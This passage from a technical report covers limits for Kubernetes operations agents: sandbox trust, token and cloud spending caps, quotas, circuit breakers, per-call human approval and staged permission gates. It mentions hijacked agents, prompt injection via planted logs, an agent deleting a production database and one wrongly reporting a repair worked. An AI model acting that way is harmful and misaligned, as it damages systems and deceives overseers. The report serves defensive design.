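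For the checkout agent, I'd start with this simpler arrangement. Agent Sandbox is worthwhile when people are waiting for the agent, or when a company runs so many sandboxes that creating each pod separately is a burden.

### What a company still has to trust

The project's documentation says that gVisor "prevents container escape", and Royal and Hockin call the isolation "ironclad", but neither page reports an attempt to break out. The admission policy's tests run against an API server without a full cluster, so they can show which specifications the server rejects but not how well gVisor confines a hostile program.

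A sandbox can also leak without anyone breaking out of it, so a stronger kernel boundary would not have prevented the AWS flaws that BeyondTrust found or the Docker Sandboxes flaw. In the AWS case, the researchers read credentials from inside the sandbox, and in the Docker case, the key never entered the virtual machine.

A flaw in gVisor or in Kata's hypervisor can let code escape the sandbox, so the company has to trust the runtime and install the fixes. Google Cloud upgrades and patches the Agent Sandbox controller for customers of its managed version, but a company that installs the open-source version has to do this itself.

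The node must also be trusted, because a sandbox protects the node from the script but doesn't normally stop someone who controls the node from reading what is in the sandbox. Confidential Containers, a project built on Kata, encrypts data while a program is using it to hide it from the machine's operator. For the checkout agent, running sandboxes on dedicated nodes is more practical. A script that breaks out then reaches a machine with no checkout pods and none of their Secrets.

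The Agent Sandbox controller creates pods under its own authority, so an attacker who takes it over may be able to create pods in any namespace it serves. Anyone with permission to delete the project's object definitions can also delete every sandbox in the cluster. Kubernetes' ordinary controls, including RBAC, network policies and quotas, still apply to sandboxes. That may change for companies that adopt Agent Substrate, which Google introduced in May for agents that make millions of very short tool calls. To save time, it moves agents on and off capacity that is already running and bypasses parts of the Kubernetes control plane. An admission policy might then check the shared capacity once and never check the individual agents.

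Requests to the sandboxes may pass through a router, which is another trusted component. The project offers it because the usual way of forwarding a port to a pod doesn't work with gVisor and Kata. In the Kata guide's example, the caller names the sandbox in a header and sends no credential. If a company deploys the router this way, anyone who can reach it and knows a sandbox's name can send requests to that sandbox, so a network policy should allow only the tool server to reach the router.

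Finally, a sandbox does not protect anything a company shares with it. Docker gives agents administrator rights inside their virtual machines, and by default it also lets them edit the developer's project folder directly. If the developer later runs a file the agent has edited, the agent's code runs outside the sandbox. Docker also offers a mode in which the agent works on a private copy of the folder. In a cluster, a storage volume that the sandbox shares with another pod creates the same risk, so the tool server should copy the log extract into the sandbox and take out only the printed result.

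## Limits on spending and on the number of actions

An agent can stay within its permissions and its sandbox and still do harm by doing too much. None of the controls described so far counts how often the checkout agent restarts its service or adds up what the company pays for the model while the agent decides. Four kinds of limit deal with quantity:

- A resource quota limits how much may exist or be reserved at one time, such as ten pods.
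- A rate limit restricts how much may happen in a given period, such as four restarts an hour.
- A budget alert sends a message once recorded spending passes a threshold.
- A spending cap stops further spending once it reaches a set amount.

Quotas and rate limits don't cap total spending or the total number of actions. Under a quota of ten pods, an agent can keep ten pods running all year, and a limit of four restarts an hour still allows 2,880 in a 30-day month. Budget alerts don't limit spending either. AWS describes its cost budgets as a way to "set spending limits", but a budget only sends notifications unless the customer configures an action. Nebius, another cloud provider, states explicitly in its documentation that a budget doesn't stop or cap usage, and advises customers who want a limit to request a lower quota.

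An operations agent can run up costs for model tokens, for computing inside the cluster, such as the pods that run investigations and scripts, and for cloud resources that Kubernetes provisions in response to a request, such as a load balancer, a disk or another machine. Each type of cost needs its own limit, because a system that measures one usually can't measure the others. KodeKloud's *Running AI Agents Safely Inside Kubernetes* recommends processor and memory limits to guard against agents that get stuck in a loop. Those limits protect the node, but an agent that spends its time waiting for a model's replies uses hardly any processor time, so it can run up a large token bill without reaching them.

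### What an investigation costs

For the diagnostic agent that InfoQ covers, a simple investigation costs 15 to 40 cents in model time. A complex one costs $1.50 to $4, or $2 to $6 with everything else included. Its builders estimate that a team running 50 investigations a day pays $3,000 to $9,000 a month.

That estimate is correct only if every investigation is complex, since 50 × 30 × $2 is $3,000 and 50 × 30 × $6 is $9,000. But the builders also write that the top tenth of complex investigations account for over 60% of spending. If all 1,500 investigations cost between $2 and $6, the most expensive tenth could account for at most 25%, which would happen if 150 cost $6 and the rest cost $2. The figures fit together much better if a tenth of all investigations are complex and the rest are simple:

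| | Investigations a month | Cost of each | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 150 | $2–6 | $300–900 |
| Simple | 1,350 | $0.15–0.40 | $203–540 |
| All | 1,500 | | $503–1,440 |

The complex investigations then make up 60% to 63% of the total, almost exactly the builders' figure. The monthly bill is about a sixth of the amount they published, plus a small amount for the computing that the simple investigations use.

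The gap between simple and complex investigations is also larger than their token counts explain. A complex investigation uses five to six times as many input tokens and three to four times as many output tokens, so at the same prices it should cost three to six times as much. The builders' prices differ by a factor of ten. They may use a more expensive model for hard cases. Another possible reason is that an agent usually sends the whole conversation again with each call. If every call adds *s* tokens, *n* calls send

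*s* + 2*s* + … + *ns* = *s* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2

so doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the input tokens. Providers often discount text they have recently processed, which softens the effect, but a loop still gets more expensive with each call.

Computing in the cluster probably accounts for little of the remaining cost. The builders' sample Job is allowed up to two processor cores and 4 GiB of memory for 15 minutes, which would cost at most 2.5 cents at an assumed 4 cents per core-hour and half a cent per GiB-hour. Most of the extra 50 cents to $2 must come from data retrieval, tools, storage and network traffic, which the builders also include in their total.

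In hindsight, the builders would start recording the cost of each investigation earlier, because a combined invoice hides the few expensive ones. Recording these costs separately also makes it easier to set caps. A cap of $8 per investigation would not interrupt any run in their published cost range, but would stop a run that had gone wrong once it reached $8.

### Token budgets at a model gateway

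A model gateway is a proxy between the agent and its model. It counts tokens, converts them into money and can refuse a call. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* documents a widely used example. An administrator gives the agent a key that works only at the gateway and attaches limits to it:

```
"budget_limits": [
  {"budget_duration": "24h", "max_budget": 40},
  {"budget_duration": "30d", "max_budget": 500}
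]
```

These amounts would suit a checkout agent that handles 20 alerts a day. If one investigation in ten is complex, model time would cost $5.70 to $15.20 a day by InfoQ's figures, so the $40 daily limit leaves room for a bad day. The monthly limit keeps a run of bad days from reaching $1,200, the cost of 30 days at $40. LiteLLM resets the daily limit at midnight UTC, so a loop that starts shortly before then can spend up to $80 in a few minutes. LiteLLM can also cap the iterations and spending of a single agent session, which would stop such a loop earlier.

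Some configurations leave a key without a working limit. LiteLLM reads past spending from a database. Without one, it logs one warning at startup, skips the global budget check and keeps serving requests. If a key belongs to a team, its owner's personal budget doesn't apply. An administrator can test the setup by giving a key a tiny budget and checking that the second of two calls fails.

The first call goes through because LiteLLM compares the limit with spending it has already recorded, and it doesn't know what a call costs until the call is over. In one sample response in its documentation, a key with a limit of $0.0000002 has spent $0.000072, or 360 times as much. The absolute amount is trivial, but the same thing happens with larger budgets. Suppose *n* calls start while recorded spending is just under the limit, and none costs more than *c*. The gateway lets all of them finish, so the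 overshoot is at most

*n* × *c*

FinOps Weekly's *AWS Updates 2026-08-27* (2026) gives the August price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model service, as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At that price, a call with 150,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs $0.60 + $0.40 = $1. If 20 such calls are running when the agent reaches its spending limit, the company pays up to $20 more than it intended.

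The overshoot grows if the company runs several copies of the gateway. With default settings, up to about 20 seconds can pass before one copy reads another's spending from the database, according to LiteLLM's documentation. If each of the 20 agents starts another call through a different copy in that time, the overshoot doubles to $40.

A gateway can prevent the overshoot by reserving the cost in advance:

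1. It counts the input tokens and reads the maximum output length from the request.
2. It calculates the most the call could cost.
3. It allows the call only if recorded spending, existing reservations and this amount together stay within the limit.
4. When the call ends, it records the actual cost and releases the rest.

The gateway has to do the third step for one call at a time, or two calls could reserve the same money. Each reservation also needs an expiry time in case a call crashes.

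Reservations tie up more of the budget than most calls use, because most replies are much shorter than the maximum. If the call above returns 1,000 tokens, it costs 62 cents, but the gateway holds a full dollar until it finishes. With $10 left, the gateway would allow only ten such calls at once, although the money would cover sixteen. With 90 cents left, it would refuse even one. Lowering the maximum output length reduces the amount held but may cut off a long answer. For a daily limit of $40, an overshoot of a few dollars hardly matters, and the simpler check is probably good enough. Reservations are more useful for prepaid accounts or very small budgets.

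Some companies would rather switch models than refuse a call when a budget runs out, and LiteLLM can do this for per-model budgets. This keeps the agent working, but its resistance to prompt injection may change during an incident, since resistance varied widely between models in Shah's LogJack tests. An attacker who can drive up spending could choose when the agent moves to a weaker model, so the fallback model needs the same testing as the first.

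### Quotas and deadlines in the cluster

A ResourceQuota limits a whole namespace and a LimitRange limits each pod or container in it, according to Kubernetes' *Policies*. A company needs both, because without a LimitRange one investigation can reserve everything the quota allows and keep the others from starting.

This quota is for the `agents` namespace, where each investigation runs as a Job:

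```
apiVersion: v1
kind: ResourceQuota
metadata: {name: agent-ceiling, namespace: agents}
spec:
  hard:
    requests.cpu: "5"
    requests.memory: 10Gi
    requests.nvidia.com/gpu: "0"
    persistentvolumeclaims: "0"
    services.loadbalancers: "0"
    count/jobs.batch: "10"
```

The first two lines under `hard` cap requests, the amounts Kubernetes reserves for a pod. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, the scheduler uses requests to choose a node, and the kubelet enforces limits while the container runs. InfoQ's sample Job requests half a core and 1 GiB of memory but may use up to two cores and 4 GiB. The quota therefore allows ten such Jobs, which together could briefly use 20 cores if the nodes have that much to spare.

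Requests are the better basis for estimating cost, because an autoscaler buys another machine when pods' requests no longer fit on the existing ones. If a namespace may request *q* cores and a core costs *p* an hour, a month of 730 hours costs at most

*q* × *p* × 730

At the assumed 4 cents per core-hour, 5 cores cost $146 a month. At half a cent per GiB-hour, 10 GiB of memory costs $36.50, so the quota caps spending on CPU and memory at about $183 a month.

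The most the company can spend is a little higher, because cloud providers charge for whole machines. If the fifth core makes the autoscaler add an eight-core node, the company pays for all eight cores. The autoscaler's maximum number of nodes is a firmer limit, but it applies to every workload in the cluster. If runaway agents use up those nodes, the checkout service may be unable to scale up during a sale.

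The conversion also covers only the resources that the quota lists. A namespace with a strict processor quota can still request any number of GPUs, and a single GPU can cost more than the rest of the namespace. The zero limits on storage claims and load balancers block two common ways of buying cloud resources through a Kubernetes request. The quota applies only in the `agents` namespace. If the agent could scale checkout, the new pods would run in `production`, which would need its own limit.

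Changing a quota doesn't affect objects that already exist. If an engineer lowers it to zero to stop a runaway agent, the quota will block new pods, but the running ones continue until somebody deletes them. Kubernetes' *Configure Memory and CPU Quotas for a Namespace* says the quota also applies when someone resizes a running pod, so an agent can't get around it by creating a small pod and then enlarging it. Kubernetes also recommends restricting who may edit or delete the quota.

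For a single investigation, a time limit may be more useful than any of this. InfoQ's sample Job sets `activeDeadlineSeconds: 900`, so Kubernetes ends it after 15 minutes, and `backoffLimit: 0`, so Kubernetes doesn't retry it after a failure. An agent stuck in a loop, making two calls a minute at 62 cents each, would cost $74.40 an hour, but the deadline would stop it after about 30 calls, or $18.60.

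The deadline doesn't prevent a second alert from starting another Job, so the quota also limits the number of Jobs. Kubernetes counts every Job that exists, including finished ones, and InfoQ's setting `ttlSecondsAfterFinished: 3600` keeps each Job for an hour after it ends. A quota of ten therefore allows at most ten new investigations in any hour, as long as nobody deletes Jobs early, and ten stuck agents would cost $186. That limit could be too strict for a large incident. In the scenario that opens InfoQ's article, 300 alerts arrive at once. A company that starts an investigation for each would have 290 refused, so it should group related alerts first.

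### Cloud budgets and late data

Cloud providers calculate bills from usage data that arrives hours later. If an agent spends money at rate *r* and the provider takes time *d* to notice and react, the overshoot is

*r* × *d*

The table applies this to the stuck agent at $74.40 an hour, on the assumption that it has no Job deadline.

| Service | What happens at the threshold | Documented delay | Overshoot |
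|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Budgets | An alert, or an action the customer has configured | Usually 8–12 hours between updates | $595–893 |
| Azure budgets | An alert, or automation the customer has built | Up to 24 hours for data, 24 for evaluation and 1 for the email | Up to $3,646 |
| Google Cloud spend caps | The service refuses new requests | "Isn't instantaneous" | No figure to calculate from |

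The AWS figures could be higher, because AWS only guarantees that it updates billing data at least once a day, according to another page of its documentation, and 24 hours at this rate cost $1,786. The Azure figure is based on the sum of the longest delays in Microsoft's *Tutorial*, which also states that a budget doesn't stop consumption. Ten stuck agents would cost ten times as much. If an alert arrives at night, the delay also includes the time until somebody reads it.

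Advice on AWS re:Post, AWS's community site, is to pair each budget with an action that enforces it. For example, AWS Budgets can apply a policy that denies permission to create resources. The budget then limits spending instead of only sending an alert, but the limit takes effect late and doesn't necessarily stop costs from resources that already exist.

Google's spend caps enforce a limit on spending. Google opened them for public preview on 27 July 2026, according to 武井's *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ*. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that the system uses quick estimates based on list prices, because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear. When a cap is reached, calls already in progress finish, and the customer pays for any overshoot. Each cap covers one service in one project, and only four services qualify: the Gemini API, Google's platform for building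 agents, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. Kubernetes nodes aren't covered, so a cap can limit what the agent spends on Gemini but not what the cluster spends on machines.

If an engineer lifts a cap during an incident, it won't take effect again that month unless somebody also raises the amount. An engineer who needs the agent for another hour could therefore leave it without a cap for three weeks.

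AWS's *Create a spend limit in Amazon Settings* describes a much broader cap, a monthly limit for a whole project, which only some customers can use so far. When spending reaches the limit, AWS pauses the project and stops all its resources. If nobody acts within 90 days, it permanently deletes the project's data. With optional controls, AWS can block new resources about seven days before spending is projected to reach the limit, which also stops autoscaling. About four days before that date, it can shut down the most expensive resources, which for virtual machines means terminating them after saving copies of their disks.

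The machines that run checkout may well be the most expensive resources in the shop's project. A runaway agent could push spending towards the limit, and AWS would then shut down the shop. AWS recommends spend limits mainly for experiments and learning, and for production only where a brief pause is acceptable. A company could put the agent's model access in a separate project, so that reaching the limit stops only the agent.

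On 19 August, AWS (2026) extended Cost Anomaly Detection, which alerts customers to unusual spending, to third-party models on Bedrock, such as Claude. Before that, an agent using Claude through Bedrock could run up an unusual bill without triggering an alert from this service. The service doesn't cap spending.

Agents can run up a large bill quickly. A post about the software company Jamf, republished as HKU SPACE's *Tokenomics at scale*, warns that one engineer's coding agent, working in a loop with an expensive model, can use more tokens in a few hours than a team uses in a week. AWS Budgets goes longer than that between updates, so the gateway should be the main cap on model tokens, and the cloud budget should serve as a check on spending that doesn't pass through the gateway.

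### An agent that keeps restarting checkout

Money is a poor measure of most damage in a cluster. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice, because they don't need an attacker. His example is an agent that keeps restarting a service whose database has failed.

Suppose checkout's database goes down at night. Payments fail, an alert starts the agent, and the agent restarts checkout. The new pods can't reach the database either, so the errors continue and the agent restarts checkout again. Each restart empties checkout's caches, so the database will get more queries when it comes back. It also removes the old pods and anything in their memory that could have helped an engineer. RBAC, the admission policy and the gateway's rules allow every restart.

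Two controls are designed for this. An action budget limits the number of changes in a period. A circuit breaker stops further attempts when the previous ones haven't worked. In Podala Narasimha's design, the breaker opens after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated refusals by the policy engine, or when a change doesn't improve the signal that triggered it. The incident then goes to a person. He doesn't suggest numbers, but a rule for checkout could look like this:

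```
before a restart of checkout:
  refuse if the breaker for checkout is open
  refuse if checkout has had 3 restarts in the last 24 hours

10 minutes after a restart:
  if the error rate has not fallen by half, count a failure
  after 2 failures in a row, open the breaker and page an engineer
```

If the agent restarts checkout every five minutes and the database stays down for eight hours, the limits have very different effects:

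| Only this limit applies | Restarts in eight hours |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Rate limit of four an hour | 32 |
| Action budget of three a day | 3 |
| Circuit breaker that opens after two failures | 2 |

The breaker count depends on the gateway blocking a second restart until it has evaluated the first. Otherwise, the agent could perform more restarts during the ten-minute wait.

The breaker alone would miss the memory leak described at the start of this report. Each restart works for a few hours, so errors fall and the breaker records a success. The agent could keep restarting checkout for weeks while nobody rolls back the faulty release. The daily budget catches this case, because a service that needs a fourth restart in a day has a problem that restarts don't solve.

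The gateway has to keep these counts for the same reason it has to enforce the other rules. A counter inside the agent's process would also reset too often. If every alert starts a new Job, each agent's counter starts at zero, and 96 agents can each restart checkout once without exceeding a limit of three. The gateway should therefore keep one count per Deployment that includes restarts by every agent and through every tool. It should also read the error rate directly from the metrics database, because a confused or hijacked agent might wrongly report that its repair had worked.

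The agent described in InfoQ has a circuit breaker that limits its reasoning cycles. In each cycle, the agent forms a hypothesis, gathers evidence and evaluates it. A simple investigation stops after eight cycles or twice the 95th percentile of cycles in earlier successful runs, whichever is lower. For example, if 95% of successful runs took three cycles or fewer, the agent stops after six. For investigations that span several systems, the fixed limit is 15 cycles. When the agent reaches its limit, it passes its evidence to a person.

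The breaker saves tokens and probably catches many agents that have stopped making progress, but it doesn't limit actions. An agent could restart checkout in each of eight cycles without exceeding the limit. The percentile is also calculated only from successful runs, which exclude any run the breaker stopped. If incidents become harder, the data won't show that the agent needed more time, so somebody should check how often an engineer finds the answer just after the breaker stops the agent.

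An admission policy can provide a backup for the restart limit, although it keeps no counts. The old restart time is still in the Deployment when a new one arrives, so the restart-only policy can compare them with one more validation:

```
- message: "wait an hour between restarts"
  expression: >-
    !('kubectl.kubernetes.io/restartedAt' in variables.before) ||
    timestamp(variables.after['kubectl.kubernetes.io/restartedAt']) -
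    timestamp(variables.before['kubectl.kubernetes.io/restartedAt'])
    >= duration('1h')
```

The rule can't read the current time, so it relies on the timestamp in the patch. If the agent sends its own patches, it can restart checkout five times in a minute by using timestamps an hour apart. The rule works only if the tool server sets the timestamp, as it does when the agent's restart tool accepts just a namespace and a name. In that case, the rule still limits the tool server's restarts even if its gateway has stopped counting them.

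### Limits that cause harm

A cap can stop an agent halfway through a repair. This isn't a problem when the agent is restarting the checkout service, because Kubernetes' controllers finish the restart without it. But suppose an agent with wider permissions has to stop the programs that write to a database, restart the database, and start the programs again. If it reaches its token limit after the first step, the programs stay down, and a service that was only slow becomes unavailable. A Job deadline can cause the same problem if the repair starts shortly before the deadline.

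The company can use reservations here too. Before the first change, the gateway checks that enough money, time and actions remain for the whole repair and for undoing it. If not, it refuses the first step, while the system is still in a known state. The undo steps should run as ordinary code, so they work even if the model is unavailable or over budget.

An attacker can also use up the budget on purpose, so that the agent is unavailable during the real attack. In the test set-up of Pasquini and colleagues, just over 100 errors within a minute raised an alert. If each alert leads to a $4 investigation, ten alerts exhaust the checkout agent's daily $40, so about a thousand failed web requests may be enough to disable it until midnight UTC. Planted text can also disable the agent by making it attempt forbidden actions until the repeated refusals open the circuit breaker. The breaker should still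 open in that case, since the agent may be hijacked.

Raising the cap only makes the attack slightly harder. It helps more to merge repeated alerts about the same fault into one investigation and to reserve part of the budget for the most serious alerts. Alerts that anyone on the internet can trigger should draw on a separate budget. Above all, the system should page an engineer when the agent reaches a limit. If the agent stops silently, people may assume that it is still handling the incident.

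Finally, limits on quantity do little against an action that is cheap and very destructive. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted a production database with one request, which no reasonable spending cap or rate limit would have stopped. If an agent may take *n* actions and the worst of them causes damage *D*, the total is at most

*n* × *D*

A cap limits how many times an agent can take an action but doesn't reduce the damage each one does. A restart does little damage, so a limit of three a day keeps the total small. Even one database deletion would do too much damage, so the company has to withhold that permission.

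## Human approval, graduated permissions and the agent's usefulness

A company can let the agent prepare an action and leave the decision to a person, rather than granting or withholding the action outright. In the memory-leak case, the checkout agent could trace the leak to the newest release and ask an engineer to approve a rollback, without permission to roll anything back by itself.

Podala Narasimha sets the amount of human involvement by what a tool does and where it does it:

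| What the tool does | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Proposes a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person merges it |
| Changes something directly | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
| Deletes something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

He would also give every tool that changes something a counterpart that only proposes the change, so that most repairs can go through review.

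### Approval, review and notification

People use "human in the loop" to describe approving a call, reviewing a Git change and receiving a notification, but these give a person quite different powers.

Each approval covers one call, which the gateway holds until an engineer answers. This suits a restart, because the service needs it immediately and it leaves nothing to maintain afterwards.

A Git review also comes before the change, but reviewers approve what the cluster should run from then on. Under GitOps, a team keeps the descriptions of its Deployments in a Git repository, and a controller such as Argo CD applies whatever reviewers merge. The agent opens a pull request, a proposed edit that a colleague can read, test and reject. This suits the rollback because, if an engineer approved a direct rollback, the repository would still specify the faulty release and Argo CD might reinstall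 it. Git review works poorly for a restart because somebody would have to commit a new timestamp every time.

An engineer who is notified after the agent acts can undo a setting or stop the next restart, but can't prevent the original action. That is probably enough if the agent restarts one service once, but useless if it deletes a database.

### What an approval covers

In Podala Narasimha's design, an approval applies to one exact call:

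1. The agent calls the restart tool for checkout.
2. The gateway suspends the call and shows an engineer who requested it, the agent's reason, the exact arguments and a dry-run comparison of the Deployment before and after.
3. If the engineer approves, the gateway records a hash of the tool's name and arguments, with an expiry time.
4. The gateway forwards the call only if its hash matches and the approval hasn't expired.

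A hijacked agent therefore can't get approval for restarting checkout and then use it to scale checkout to zero, because different arguments produce a different hash. But two identical restarts produce the same hash. If an approval lasts 30 minutes, the agent could restart checkout at 02:14 and again at 02:20 with the same approval. To prevent this, the gateway has to mark each approval as used or include a unique request number in the hash.

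The hash also doesn't cover the state of the cluster. If the engineer takes ten minutes to wake up and answer, checkout may have recovered by then, or a colleague may have rolled back the release, and the restart would only empty the caches of a healthy service. A sale may also have started, and three pods may no longer be enough to carry the traffic while the fourth restarts.

*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a system that repairs slow services on Kubernetes. Just before acting, the system rechecks resource quotas, whether the disruption budget allows an eviction, whether a maintenance window applies, and how many other repairs are in progress. None of these checks establishes whether the service is still slow. A gateway could repeat the query that raised the alert and drop the repair request if the alert has cleared.

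The tool server can also tie the restart to the version of checkout that the engineer saw. JSON Patch, one of the formats in which Kubernetes accepts changes, has a `test` operation that makes the whole patch fail if a value is different from the one expected:

```
[
  {"op": "test",
   "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/image",
   "value": "registry.example/checkout@sha256:4be1..."},
  {"op": "add",
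   "path": "/spec/template/metadata/annotations/kubectl.kubernetes.io~1restartedAt",
   "value": "2026-10-07T02:24:00Z"}
]
```

If a colleague has changed the image in the meantime, the API server rejects the restart and the agent has to ask for approval again. Testing the Deployment's version number instead would catch every change, but an autoscaler resizing checkout during the incident would then repeatedly invalidate approvals. The `add` line works only if the pod template already has at least one annotation.

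Pull requests have the same problem. An agent that can push to its own branch could add a commit after a colleague has approved the earlier ones. Git hosting services can usually discard an approval when a new commit arrives, and a company that lets an agent open pull requests should turn that setting on.

### Approval by habit

Podala Narasimha lists approval fatigue among the risks that remain in his design. An engineer who has approved hundreds of sensible requests may stop reading them. He doesn't measure this, and neither do the experiments on operations agents. In the ARBITER tests, for example, a script approved every plan that passed the automatic checks. Of the 22 systems in Zhao and colleagues' study, none had an evaluation that placed it at the supervised level, which falls between read-only investigation and bounded autonomy. Per-action approval is the usual advice for production,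 but there is very little evidence on how well human approvers perform.

The closest available measurement comes from Progent, a system that writes a tool policy for each task and asks for approval when an update would widen it. Shi and colleagues simulated two human reviewers. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time with a reviewer who approved everything. None succeeded when the reviewer rejected malicious addresses and never granted unrestricted use of sensitive tools, such as sending money. The difference was small, probably because the policy-writing model proposed few of the permissions that attackers needed.

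Requests from operations agents are harder to review. If a planted log entry has convinced the agent that the web server is outdated, the approval request will contain a fluent explanation of why an upgrade is urgent. Because the agent's summary isn't independent evidence, the reviewer should see the underlying evidence, such as the error graph and the log lines, and where each came from.

Progent also gives some idea of how often an agent would ask for approval. In its test, only 6% of policy updates widened the policy and needed approval. But if a task involves ten independent updates, the chance of at least one request is 1 − 0.94^10, or 46%. The test also allowed all non-sensitive read-only tools from the start, so a cluster agent whose reading is restricted as well would ask more often.

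Most requests from a good agent deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that engineers are careless. Suppose the agent makes 20 requests a day and one in 500 is harmful. The engineers see one bad request every 25 days, after approving 499 good ones. A company can find out whether they would notice it by occasionally sending test requests that should be rejected, such as a restart of the wrong service, with the gateway set to discard them even if they are approved. If engineers approve six of 20 test requests, they catch about 70% of such requests. The gateway's timestamps also help, because an engineer who approves a long change two seconds after opening it hasn't read it.

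The other remedy is to ask for human approval less often. If a fixed rule can decide whether to allow an action, for example by checking whether checkout has already had three restarts today, the agent doesn't need to wake anyone to approve it.

### Four phases and their gates

The diagnostic agent that InfoQ covers gains permissions in four phases. In shadow mode, the agent works on production data, and engineers compare its diagnoses with known outcomes afterwards. In the read-only phase, the on-call engineer sees its hypotheses and evidence during the incident and can accept, reject or edit the diagnosis. In the limited-repair phase, the agent may carry out low-risk actions, such as restarting a pod, if an operator explicitly approves them. In the last phase, it resolves routine incidents alone and hands over to a person when its confidence is low or the repair is outside its scope.

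| Move | Minimum sample | Required results |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow to read-only | 100 incidents in at least three domains | Over 95% correct diagnoses; no attempt at an unsafe action |
| Read-only to limited repair | 150 incidents | Operators agree with over 90% of diagnoses and accept over 80% with minimal edits; no recommendation outside scope |
| Limited repair to autonomous | 100 approved repairs | Over 99% completed successfully; under 1% rolled back; over 95% of escalations correct; sign-off from the operations lead and the platform owner |

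"Minimal edits" means that the operator changed the wording, order or supporting evidence but not the type of cause or repair. The agent goes back one phase if its accuracy falls below 92% over 30 days, if more than 2% of its repairs have to be rolled back, or if it acts outside its scope. The demotion thresholds are looser than the promotion thresholds so that an agent near a threshold doesn't move back and forth every week. The builders expect other teams to choose their own numbers.

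Colleagues review each change of phase in Git. Four phases in three environments require twelve sets of permissions, and a set can easily be too broad. For example, the published sample for limited repair lists the verbs `patch` and `delete` next to the resources `pods`, `logs` and `events`. If the template turns those lists into a single rule, the agent can delete pods directly, which ignores the disruption budget that an eviction would respect. It can also edit or delete Events, the short records of what happened to each object that anyone investigating a bad repair would want.

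### How much the last gate proves

With exactly 100 repairs, "under 1% rolled back" means that none were, because one rollback in 100 is already 1%. If each repair independently has a probability *p* of needing a rollback, the agent passes with probability

(1 − *p*)^100

An agent with a true rollback rate of 2%, twice the gate's intended limit, has about a 13% chance of passing after 100 repairs. The builders also set 100 repairs as a minimum, not a fixed sample size, so a team that sees one rollback can keep counting repairs until the agent passes. One rollback in 101 repairs is a rate of 0.99%, which is low enough.

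| True rollback rate | Passes after 100 repairs | Passes if the team goes on to 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% | 91% |
| 1% | 37% | 73% |
| 2% | 13% | 40% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 3.6% |

One extra repair triples the chance that the agent with a true rollback rate of 2% passes. Choosing the sample size in advance avoids this problem. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1% would require 299 repairs without a rollback. Under the limit of three restarts a day, the checkout agent would take at least 34 days to complete 100 repairs and 100 days to complete 299.

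The demotion rule has a similar weakness. InfoQ gives no period for the 2% limit. If the team counts from the day of promotion, one rollback in the first 49 repairs exceeds it. A good agent with a true rollback rate of 0.5% would have at least one rollback in those 49 repairs about 22% of the time.

A larger sample wouldn't help with the checkout agent, because nobody can roll back a restart. The old pods are gone, and there is no earlier setting to restore. Even if the agent restarted checkout every morning for no reason, its rollback rate would be zero. For restarts, the team should instead count how often the alert cleared and stayed clear, and how often an engineer had to step in within the next few hours.

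The gate also counts only approved repairs, so it measures the agent and the engineer together. Suppose 5% of the agent's proposals are wrong, and the engineer refuses four out of five of those and approves everything else. Out of 1,000 proposals, 960 go ahead and ten of them are wrong, a rate of about 1%. In the autonomous phase, all 1,000 would go ahead, including the 50 wrong ones. The team should therefore count refused proposals as failures when it decides on promotion.

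The gate before it has the opposite problem, because operators who accept everything out of habit will easily produce an acceptance rate over 80%. They may also agree with a diagnosis because they read it before forming their own. Shadow mode is the best-designed phase in this respect, because engineers compare the diagnosis with an outcome they already know. A team could keep some of this independent checking in later phases by hiding the agent's diagnosis on a random tenth of incidents until the engineer has written their own.

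### Four permitted repairs on a test cluster

Strict limits could also leave an agent with too little to do. ARBITER is one of the few systems whose developers have tested narrow permissions on a running cluster. It tries to keep services within a latency target. Its planner can be a set of fixed rules or a language model, and in either case it can only name one action and one target, within these caps:

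| Action | Most it may change |
|---|---|
| Add a copy of a service | One pod |
| Give a container more processor time | A tenth of a core |
| Evict a pod so that it moves elsewhere | One pod |
| Return a service to its earlier image | No added capacity |

The planner has no permission to change the cluster. A separate program validates the proposal against the caps and a list of forbidden targets, and then makes the change.

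Habibi and Leon-Garcia injected faults into a four-node cluster running a demonstration social network of about 25 services, and ran each condition five times. Their main comparison was with Kubernetes' horizontal pod autoscaler, which adds pods when processor use rises. The latency figures below are medians of the time within which 99% of requests finished.

| Injected fault | ARBITER with fixed rules | Autoscaler |
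|---|---|---|
| New image that wastes processor time | Rolled back in 5 of 5 runs, after 79 seconds on average; 399.8 requests per second | Ran five copies of the faulty image; 399.8 requests per second |
| New image that waits before answering | Rolled back in 5 of 5, after 80 seconds; 398.3 requests per second | Did nothing; 183.2 requests per second |
| Overload on the node of a service behind the front end | Acted on the right service in 5 of 5; 2.39 seconds | Never acted on that service; 3.12 seconds |
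| A pod that starves its neighbours of processor time | Moved one pod safely in 5 of 5; 112.2 seconds; 560.6 requests per second | 103.2 seconds; 620.1 requests per second |

The second row shows the most impressive result. The faulty image used no extra processor time, so the autoscaler had nothing to react to and throughput fell by more than half. In the last row, ARBITER completed its repair every time, but it was slower than the autoscaler and served fewer requests. Habibi and Leon-Garcia claim no speed advantage in that case.

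All four faults suit the permitted actions. For example, the rules roll back a release if its image changed within the 240 seconds before the service became slow, and the test of that rule consisted of changing the image under load. Checkout's memory leak would take hours to slow the service down, so the rule wouldn't apply, and ARBITER would probably add a pod or some processor time instead. The developers say that ARBITER doesn't directly solve memory leaks. Tests with faults chosen in this way can show that the system finds a repair that is on its list and that the caps don't prevent it, but not how many real incidents the four actions cover.

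The comparison also doesn't measure how much the caps reduce the agent's usefulness. The autoscaler can't roll back anything, so its poor results show the value of having rollback at all. Measuring the effect of the caps would require running the same planner on the same faults with wider permissions, which nobody did.

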